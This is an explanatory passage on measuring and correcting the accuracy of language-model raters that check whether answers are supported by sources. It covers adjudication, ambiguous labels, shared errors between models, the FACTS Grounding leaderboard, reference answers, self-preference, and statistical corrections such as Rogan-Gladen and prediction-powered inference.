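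The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed disputes instead of labelling from scratch. In each round, a model that disagreed with the current label submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided whether this was stronger than the existing explanation. A specialist may be able to judge evidence that would have taken hours to find. They could also accept a persuasive but wrong explanation, and the hidden tests make it possible to measure how often that happens.

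A second opinion can also be wrong. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the researchers had someone check their reference answers on 100 questions. The checker chose a different answer on 7% of them. The researchers suspected that about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were the checker's mistakes.

### Adjudication and the SAFE study

Adjudication means judging disputed items again to find out who was right. A prominent example is the test of SAFE, a Google DeepMind system that Wei and colleagues presented in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts, and a language model checks each one against Google Search results. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000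 facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements (95% confidence interval about 67% to 83%).

The models in Nahum and colleagues' study also agreed with the labels on 72% of items, but they were right in only 46% of the disagreements. A rater with 72% agreement can therefore be much more accurate than the labels or slightly less accurate.

The 76% is not SAFE's accuracy, which also depends on the facts where SAFE and the people agreed. If a is the share of those shared verdicts that are correct, then

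SAFE's accuracy = 0.72a + 0.28 × 0.76 = 0.72a + 0.21.

SAFE and the human raters agreed on 72% of the facts. If a is the share of those agreements that are correct, SAFE is right on 93% of all the facts when a is 1 and on 86% when a is 0.9. The human raters were right in at most 24 of the 100 re-read disagreements, so their accuracy is at most 0.72a + 0.07. SAFE is therefore more accurate by at least about 15 points for any value of a. Re-reading disagreements can show which of two raters is better, but measuring the accuracy of either one also requires checking the agreements.

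The human raters may have been easy to outperform. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry's claims, remarked that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Nahum and colleagues' results support this concern. They had three lightly screened crowd workers label each of 400 items, and the workers' agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). Majority voting does little to improve such labels.

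An adjudication's outcome also depends on what evidence the adjudicator may use. Suppose human raters judge facts from one encyclopedia article, while the adjudicator can search the web, as SAFE does. If a fact is true but missing from the article, the raters are right to call it unsupported, but the adjudicator will count this as a mistake. An entailment rater's adjudicator should therefore work from the same source that the rater is supposed to use.

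Wide access to evidence doesn't guarantee correct verdicts either. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two of SAFE's errors. In one, SAFE rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays because the short extracts in the search results did not mention them, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim. In the other, misleading extracts led it to assume that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

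### Items with more than one defensible label

If an item has no right label, adjudication can't find one. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) studied 225 sentence pairs labelled neutral (neither entailment nor contradiction) in an older dataset. Five people relabelled each pair and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

| How the five people split | Pairs | Average confidence |
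|---|---|---|
| All the same | 105 | 5.4 |
| Four to one | 68 | 4.9 |
| Three to two | 39 | 4.7 |
| Across all three labels | 13 | 4.8 |

Given these splits, two randomly chosen people would agree on the label for about 73% of the pairs. A rater that always gave the most popular label would match a randomly chosen person on 84% of them, and no rater could do better. This limit would probably be higher in a typical validation set, because neutral pairs may be harder than average and two labels leave less room for disagreement than three. People were only somewhat less confident about the pairs that divided them, so asking annotators how sure they are is not a reliable way to find such pairs.

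Better guidelines remove some of the disagreement. Shin and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.28 when they used their own ideas of what counts as factual. The researchers then wrote a four-step procedure. Annotators look for a mention of each concrete thing in the claim, then for evidence of each descriptive word, then for evidence of any feeling or preference. Finally, they check whether the things are related as the claim states, for instance whether the customer chose a plan *because of* its dental coverage. A claim passes only if every part does. With these instructions, kappa rose to 0.58.

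Kappa reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed the claims that people could not agree on, 31 about feelings and 53 about relations. Removing disagreements raises kappa automatically, so the second increase doesn't mean that the annotators became more reliable. It also makes the test easier, so a rater validated on the remaining 410 claims may do worse in practice, where customers' feelings and motives come up repeatedly.

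Rating smaller units can help too. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) split texts into short questions and answers. In one article, a man with measles has died and the cause of death is unknown. The claim "The man died of measles" becomes "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How did someone die? From measles", which it doesn't. Crowd workers reached substantial agreement on items like these. The method deals with partial support, but it wouldn't settle whether a concerned customer is frustrated.

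For the items that remain, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting people select every label they consider reasonable. The usual method makes them pick one, so a person who finds both labels reasonable has to choose between them, and a model may choose differently.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 items have one right label, and both labels are defensible for the other 200. Human annotators who have to choose one label always pick "unsupported" for those 200. One rater is right on 90% of the clear items and also picks "unsupported" for the rest, so it scores (720 + 200) / 1,000 = 92% against the annotators' labels. Another is right on 95% of the clear items but picks "supported" for the rest, so it scores 76%. If either label counts as correct on the 200, the scores are 92% and 96%, and the second rater ranks higher, as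 it should given its better accuracy on the clear items.

This example is extreme, but instructions can easily change how a model breaks ties. On Seo and colleagues' ambiguous items, o1 answered "supported" about 86% of the time with a plain prompt and 60% with nine worked examples. Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual method of selecting a rater with their own across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. In the largest gap they report, the rater selected by the usual method performed 31% worse than the one selected by theirs.

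Collecting more single choices doesn't solve the problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that single choices can't show how many people found both labels reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option does show this if people are told to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a rater as three ratings without it.

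### A sound procedure

A developer can combine these lessons as follows:

1. Sort the validation items into four groups, according to whether the rater and the label each accept the answer, and draw a random sample from every group.
2. Mix the samples and give them to an adjudicator who sees the question, the answer and the rater's source, but neither verdict. Including agreements also keeps the adjudicator from knowing which items are in dispute.
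3. Have a second person judge the same items independently, and let the two discuss their differences. A few hidden items with known answers will show how careful they are.
4. Offer a third option for items on which both labels are defensible.
5. Scale the results from each sample up to the size of its group.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, in which the rater and the labels agree on 85%:

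| Group | Answers | Sample | Rater right | Rater wrong | Both labels defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 700 | 100 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Both reject | 150 | 50 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rater accepts | 90 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the label accepts | 60 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 |

In the scaled-up estimate, the rater is right on about 872 answers and wrong on 84, and 44 have no single right label. Its accuracy on the clear answers is 91%. Its TNR is 63% against the original labels (150 of 240 answers rejected) and 77% after adjudication (162 of about 210 clearly unsupported answers rejected).

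A developer who re-read only the disagreements and assumed that all the agreements were correct would estimate the TNR at 87%. The difference comes mainly from the first row, where 3 errors in a sample of 100 represent an estimated 21 unsupported answers that both the rater and the label accepted. That estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 1% to 8.5%, and this uncertainty alone would put the TNR anywhere from 65% to 83%. When most answers are supported, the largest sample should therefore come from the answers that both the rater and the label accepted.

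## Can a stronger model replace the human raters?

A stronger model can do most of the labelling, but people still have to check how accurate its labels are. A model can read every cited passage, or a whole novel, for much less money than human raters. Human labels for the 26 books in FABLES cost $5,200, and TREC could not afford to have its assessors read more than the first passage cited for each sentence. A model also doesn't tire, and many of the TREC assessors' mistakes came from careless reading.

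The main difficulty is that comparing a rater with a stronger model measures whether the two models agree, and they can agree on a wrong verdict.

### Shared errors

Two raters that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on 100%, although each is still wrong on 10%. Agreement rises as their errors become more alike, and a developer could easily mistake the rise for better accuracy.

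Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared the errors of ten raters and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. In the example, this correlation would make both raters wrong on 2.9% of items instead of 1%. They would agree on 86% of items, and 3.4% of their shared verdicts would be wrong instead of 1.2%. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even ones from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a difference that looked statistically significant was no longer significant after accounting for shared errors.

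Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a cheap and fast model built for making decisions, with three language models. On one set of health questions, when Jev was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. Across the datasets, the median of the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors.

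An "error" here means a disagreement with the human label. Some of the 84 could be mistakes in the labels, like the ones Nahum and colleagues found, but a vote among models can't establish which ones are. The kappa of 0.60 between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on disputed TREC items is ambiguous for the same reason.

Shared errors can also distort the ranking of systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) scored models by comparing their answers with those of another model, the labeller. Labellers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from their own family, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

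Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that scoring systems by their agreement with an imperfect labeller can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose a labeller is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two systems are also right on those 80, but the first is right on 5 more and the second on 10 more. The first system shares 15 of the labeller's mistakes, so it matches the labeller on 95 questions. The second shares only 10 and matches on 90, so it gets the lower score even though it is more accurate.

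### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard uses raters from three companies and tests them against human labels to limit these problems. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Systems write long responses, and a response passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The raters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

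The researchers tested seven prompts with each rater on 402 human-labelled responses and chose the one with the highest macro F1 for each rater. For Gemini and GPT-4o, this was a prompt that asks for JSON output with a label and a supporting excerpt for each sentence. For Claude, it was a simpler prompt that asks for a label for each sentence and then an overall verdict. The last column and the bottom row of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

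| Rater | Agreement with people | Grounded responses accepted (TPR) | Ungrounded responses caught (TNR) | Share rated grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 95% | 44% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 83% | 68% | 75% |
| Always "grounded" | 85% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Gemini agreed with people more often than a program that accepts everything. Kappa is between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three raters, which is moderate at best. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers measured them on the same responses they used to choose the prompts.

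Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o caught 68% of ungrounded responses with the JSON prompt but only 2% with one based on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The best prompt also depended on the measure used to choose it. Balanced accuracy would have favored a prompt for Claude that checks each part of the response separately. With that prompt, Claude caught 79% of ungrounded responses and accepted 78% of grounded ones, but it would have rated only 69% of the responses grounded, compared with the true 85%.

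A system's score is the average share of its responses that the three raters accept. On the human-labelled responses, this average would be 82%, fairly close to the human figure of 85%, because GPT-4o's strictness offsets Gemini's leniency. The raters differed in the same way on the leaderboard, where Gemini gave every system its highest score and GPT-4o its lowest.

Averaging also reduces self-preference. Jacovi and colleagues found that the raters scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Some of that gap could be a real difference in quality. The published figures for the three rater models still show an advantage of about 2 points after adjustment for each rater's strictness and each system's average score. This advantage is small, but the final scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were 80.0, 79.4 and 78.8, so one rater's preference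 could have changed their order.

Averaging the verdicts of three raters reduces the advantage a model gets from rating its own answers to a third of its size. But a system from a fourth company gets no such advantage, and averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all three raters make.

The leaderboard also fails a response as evasive if all three raters consider it inadequate. For example, a system asked why revenue fell in the third quarter could answer that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall. The rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

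### The 2025 version

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the three raters with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the prompt. It tested the candidates on 320 human-labelled responses, 79% of which people had accepted. The TNR figures are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Rater | Prompt | Agreement with people | TPR | TNR |
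|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 76% | 83% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | New | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 79% | 93% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 76% | 88% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 68% | 79% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 81% | 99% | 15% |

The two chosen raters catch far more ungrounded responses than the ones they replaced, but stronger models alone don't explain the improvement. With the old prompt, GPT-5 caught about as many as GPT-4o. The new prompt raised GPT-5's TNR from 28% to 68% but lowered its TPR from 93% to 73%.

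Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest agreement of the raters but caught the fewest ungrounded responses, so a developer who chose a rater by agreement would have picked the one worst at finding them.

Averaging worked less well here than in the first version because both new raters were too strict. They rated 77% and 64% of the responses grounded, for an average of 70%, about 8 points below the human figure.

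The two raters may favor models from their own families, but that can't explain most of the ranking. The top four grounding scores went to models from Google and OpenAI, the companies that made the raters, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3 scored only 50% and 36%, below Claude 4.5 Opus at 62%.

The 2025 suite added three other tests, whose raters all receive human-written or human-checked reference material. In the factual recall test, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times against a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, but kept the single rater because the panel ranked the systems in the same order. In the web search test, they use Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, to compare answers with references.

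### Why a correct reference matters more than a strong rater

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a rater gains from a reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions, which took about an hour per question. They judged six models' answers to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions. Each answer got three human judgements, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

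One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts over the first nine months. The payments total $21,000, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for nine months. A rater that mistakes the $3,000 paid so far for the expense will reject the right answer and accept a wrong one that makes the same error. A reference gives the rater the correct figure.

The table gives each rater's kappa with the human experts when grading one answer at a time. Questions the rater had answered correctly itself are listed separately from those the rater had answered incorrectly.

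| Rater | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was little better than chance at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one.

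A reference helps the raters mainly by being correct, whoever wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the raters' kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain mistakes. Models' unchecked answers can be poor references. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning. They recommend that people at least verify model-written references, which takes less work than writing new ones.

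Raters don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* swapped in references that conflicted with what the models had learned in training, and the raters often failed to grade by them. Krumdick and colleagues also saw raters overrule a faulty reference and grade the answer correctly. This helps when the reference is wrong but is a problem when the source is fiction or contains new facts. A reference can also mislead a rater when many answers are acceptable, as with the news summaries in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*.

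For questions about a document, the relevant text can largely serve as a reference. A model that labels a validation set should therefore have better evidence than the rater it checks, such as the whole source or a verified answer. GPT-4 Turbo's success as a ground-truth rater on NarrativeQA depended on such evidence, because it only had to compare short answers.

### Do models prefer their own output?

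Krumdick and colleagues found that LLM raters accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. The gap was particularly large when the raters had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference, and a human reference narrowed it.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that models favored their own text less when given a narrower rating question. They took 1,000 human-written passages from each of two search-query datasets and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase them without changing the facts. Both models then scored the originals and paraphrases from 1 to 5. When asked to rate general quality, both preferred the paraphrases. When asked to rate how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 had no significant preference, but Llama 2 still scored its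 own paraphrases higher, by 0.56 points on one dataset and 0.23 on the other.

The researchers also put false answers into the models' paraphrases. When asked to rate quality, both models still preferred their own false passages to true human-written ones. When asked to rate suitability, GPT-3.5 strongly preferred the true passages, but on one dataset Llama 2 favoured its own false passages even more than when rating quality.

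This preference can extend to other models' work. GPT-3.5 rated Llama 2's paraphrases slightly higher in quality than its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the rater, and the paraphrases were more predictable than the human originals. A rater from another company may therefore still favour model-written text over human writing.

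Asking a narrow question may not fully prevent a model from being lenient toward its own output either. In FABLES, GPT-4 Turbo only had to check claims against a novel, but it caught 3 of the 17 unfaithful claims in its own summaries, a much smaller share than it caught in other models' summaries.

### How many human labels can a model save?

A developer can also combine many model labels with a few human ones, using the human labels to estimate the model's bias and remove it. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human labels, then even with unlimited model verdicts

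value of n human labels ≤ n / (1 − ρ²).

When the rater's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the system it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the model's ratings to 100 human labels is then equivalent to having at most 200 human labels, so the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

People still have to measure the LLM rater's errors. If a system is wrong on 10% of items and the rater is also wrong on 10%, estimating the rater's bias takes nearly as many human labels as estimating the system's error rate directly.

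Rater A from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60. When the source supports 80% of a system's answers, 100 human labels combined with rater A's verdicts are worth at most 156 human labels alone. When the source supports 95%, the limit is 125. For the three original FACTS raters, the error rates on the human-labelled responses give a limit of 120 to 124 if a developer uses one rater at a time.

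The proof has several assumptions:

- Human labels are the truth, and both they and the model's verdicts are yes or no. A similar limit holds for one standard correction method when the model gives probabilities instead.
- The developer samples items uniformly at random. Sampling separately from different groups of items can save somewhat more, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely more than doubled the value of human labels for frontier systems.
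- The correction method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how the rater's errors depend on the text.
- The rater is no better at judging than the system is at its task. If the rater makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from twice the labels to four times.

The last assumption is the most important for entailment raters. Checking whether a passage supports a claim can be much easier than finding the passage and writing the answer, so a good rater may save more than half of the human labels when the system is weak. Saving that many becomes harder as systems improve. When 95% of a system's answers are supported, the rater has to agree with people on more than 95% of items to save more than half of the labels.

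Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons mostly stayed below that factor. The only exception with yes-or-no verdicts was when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

### When are stronger-model labels defensible?

Labels from a stronger model are reasonable for trying out prompts, comparing systems that differ widely in quality, or finding suspicious answers for people to read. They are weak evidence when measuring a rater's accuracy, detecting small differences between systems, or evaluating systems that may be better than the labelling model.

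If a developer uses a stronger model's labels as ground truth, people should check a sample from the same systems and sources. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set like this to estimate several models' accuracy and shared errors, and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. The check doesn't necessarily require rare expertise. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers rated answers about Korean fire-safety law with a kappa of 0.88, because they had the official answers and the relevant documents in front of them.

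As in the adjudication example, the sample has to include many of the answers that the model accepted. If the model accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and a person checks 100 of those and finds no mistakes, the 900 could still include about 33 unsupported answers. The model's TNR could then be as low as 75%, even if all 100 of its rejections are right.

Developers can find some of a rater's faults without new human labels. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, gives three raters from different developers a reference solution and takes the median of their scores. For every case, the raters also grade three control answers: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A rater that gives the last two high marks is unreliable. A developer could test an entailment rater similarly by pairing answers with the wrong documents.

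## How can a rater's known errors be corrected in its scores?

Developers who know how often a rater makes each kind of error can estimate what a system's score would have been without those errors. The two main methods are the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the rater's TPR and TNR, and prediction-powered inference, which uses the average difference between the rater's verdicts and human ones on a random sample. Both correct only the overall score, not the individual verdicts, so neither can show whether a particular answer is supported.

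### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rearranging the earlier formula for a system's reported share gives

reported share = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true share + (1 − TNR).

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade answers.

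Rater A, the lenient rater from the earlier example, has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60, and it rated 84% of a system's answers as supported. The corrected share is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%, which is the true value. The formula works because rater A would rate 40% of answers as supported if none were, and 95% if all were. The observed 84% is 44 points above that minimum, out of a possible 55.

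The formula can return impossible values. If rater A reported 97%, the corrected share would be 104%. Lee and colleagues cut off such values at 0% or 100%, but a result far outside that range suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong for these answers.

In practice, developers have to estimate the TPR and TNR from answers that people have labelled. With the reported share still at 84%, the corrected share would be 76% if the TNR were 0.50 and 83% if it were 0.70. Suppose people label 350 randomly chosen answers and find 70 unsupported, of which rater A rejects 42. Its measured TNR is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.48 to 0.71. Because of the uncertainty in the TNR alone, the corrected share could be anywhere from 75% to 83%. With only 20 unsupported answers, the range would be 67% to 85%.

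The TPR and the reported share are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for all three uncertainties. With 350 labels and 10,000 answers that only the rater has judged, it runs from about 74% to 86%. The interval around the uncorrected score is much narrower, at 83.3% to 84.7%, but it doesn't contain the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, except where the rater's two kinds of error cancelled out. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

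The correction adds uncertainty, though. The 350 human labels alone would give an interval of about 76% to 84%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error in the numerator, and the rater's 10,000 extra verdicts don't offset that.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the correction is better only for systems with between 17% and 83% supported answers. None of the seven raters they checked met these conditions when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore useful mainly because developers may be able to reuse one set of labels for many systems.

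### Which answers should people label?

Unsupported answers are usually the scarce ones, so it often pays to label more of them than a random sample would contain. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels by the rule

unsupported / supported ≈ (1 / reported share − 1) × √[(1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR)].

For rater A this gives about 0.54, so 35% of the labelled answers should be unsupported instead of the 20% that occur naturally. With 350 labels, this reduces the margin of error modestly, from 5.7 points to 5.4. The reduction is larger for a weaker system, whose score depends more on the TNR.

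Developers can't tell which answers are unsupported before labelling them, so they need a way to find more unsupported answers. They can take answers from weaker systems or alter passages to create errors, but these errors may be easier or harder for the rater to detect than those in actual use.

Another way is to label more of the answers the rater rejected. This distorts the measured TNR unless the developer scales the results back to the original proportions. If people labelled 100 answers rater A accepted and 100 it rejected, they would find about 10 unsupported answers among the accepted ones and 75 among the rejected ones. Rater A would seem to catch 75 of 85 unsupported answers, for a TNR of 0.88, when its real TNR is 0.60.

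### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that needs no error rates and makes no assumptions about the model whose verdicts it uses. In its simplest form, a developer would apply it to rater A like this:

1. The rater judges 10,000 answers and accepts 84%.
2. People label another 350 answers from the same system, chosen at random, and accept 287 of them (82%).
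3. The rater judges those 350 as well and accepts 301 (86%).
4. The average human-minus-rater difference is 82% − 86% = −4 points.
5. The estimate is 84% − 4 points = 80%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 82%. But the rater accepted a larger share of this sample than of the other 10,000 answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many supported answers. The method uses the rater's scores to correct part of this sampling error and the human labels to correct the rater's bias.

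The confidence interval depends on how much the differences vary. If the rater wrongly accepted 28 of the 350 answers and wrongly rejected 14, the difference is −1 for 28 answers, +1 for 14 and 0 for the other 308. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.344, so their average over 350 answers has a standard error of 1.84 points. The rater's average over 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.37 points. The combined standard error is 1.88 points, which gives a 95% interval of 80% ± 3.7 points.

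PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, multiplies the rater's contribution by a weight, which is about 0.63 for rater A. If a rater's scores barely predict the human labels, its weight is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. Plain prediction-powered inference doesn't use this weight, so a bad enough rater can make its estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

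Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people label a random sample. The table applies their variance formulas to rater A and a system with 80% of its answers supported, with 10,000 answers judged only by the rater.

| Method | Margin of error with 350 human labels | Human labels needed for ±3 points |
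|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | 680 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.7 | 1,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.7 | 540 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 | 450 |

The correction reduces the number of labels needed, but only to a limited extent, as Dorner and colleagues' bound predicts. Halving any of these margins takes at least four times as many labels, so a developer should first decide how small a difference matters.

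The intervals seem to be reliable on real data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested them on several collections of human and model scores and found that they contained the true value about as often as they should, or more often. In one of these collections, a very hard case, a model predicted whether a conference would accept each paper. The model accepted 50% of papers, while the conference accepted 28%, and the correlation between their decisions was only 0.11. With a correlation that low, the correction can remove the bias, but using the model saves almost no labelling.

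### What each method assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the rater has the same TPR and TNR on the new answers as on the labelled ones, but it allows the share of supported answers to differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average human-minus-rater difference is the same in both sets. This is true, apart from chance variation, when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, but it may not hold when the labels come from elsewhere.

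Suppose the labelled answers come from an older system. Only 60% of its answers are supported, but rater A reports 73%, so correcting by the average difference means subtracting 13 points. Rater A reports 84% for the new system, which this correction lowers to 71%, although the true share is 80%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 80% because rater A's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation and prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason.

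Their argument depends on the error rates staying the same, and keeping the rater's instructions fixed doesn't ensure that. In the earlier example of a rival system with 75% supported answers, rater A had a TNR of only 0.30 and reported 89%. Correcting with the old TNR of 0.60 also gives 89%, so the 14-point error remains. A fresh random sample of the rival's answers would reveal the problem, and prediction-powered inference based on that sample would be right on average.

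For a single system, labeling a random sample of its own answers and applying PPI++ is usually better than using the Rogan-Gladen correction. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes sense when new labels are unavailable and there is evidence that the rater's error rates are stable.

### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. A language model writes questions and answers, some of them deliberately wrong, from the developer's own documents, and ARES trains three small raters on them. One judges whether the passage is relevant to the question, one whether the passage supports the answer, and one whether the answer is relevant. ARES then uses a set of human labels to correct the raters' scores.

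The most relevant test for entailment raters used two datasets with human AIS labels, and 200 labels for each correction.

| Dataset | Rater's accuracy | ARES estimate of supported answers | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 62.5% | 47.8% | 45.8% |
| News summaries | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.9% |

Both estimates are within 2.5 points, even though the first rater was wrong on more than a third of the items. A corrected score can therefore be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. But an estimate from 200 random human labels alone would often be this close too, with a margin of error of about 7 points on the first dataset and 5 on the second. Two results are too few to show how much the rater contributed.

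To test ranking, Saad-Falcon and colleagues created nine artificial systems with true scores from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. ARES used 300 human labels in total, while the comparison method used 150 for each system, or 1,350. ARES's rankings still had a Kendall's tau 0.08 higher on average. These tests covered the two kinds of relevance but not support. The researchers report that the correction improved the rankings, but it is unclear why. Plain prediction-powered inference with one shared set of labels subtracts the same amount from every system's score, which can't change their order, so the improvement must come from some other part of the procedure.

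On one set of search questions, tau for passage relevance rose from 0.44 with 100 human labels to 0.72 with 150, 0.89 with 300 and 1.0 with 400. The researchers recommend at least 150. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered tau in five of six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.17.

### Moving the threshold

Some raters return a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. Moving the threshold changes the TPR and TNR, so it can also serve as a correction. Godbole and Jia compared three ways of using human labels with Bespoke-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth:

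- adjusting the share afterwards with the Rogan-Gladen formula (they call this "adjusted counts")
- choosing the threshold at which the rater's reported share is closest to the human one
- choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy

They fitted each method on one system's claims, applied it to the other five systems, and repeated this for each system. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

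| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Threshold for matching share | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older news summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Only the matching threshold helped on all four parts. The Rogan-Gladen correction made scores worse on three of them. It did worst when fitted on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an average error of 65.6 points on the older news summaries. That system had the fewest unsupported claims, too few to estimate the TNR well. Godbole and Jia advise against fitting this correction on the best system, though a developer might be most interested in that one.

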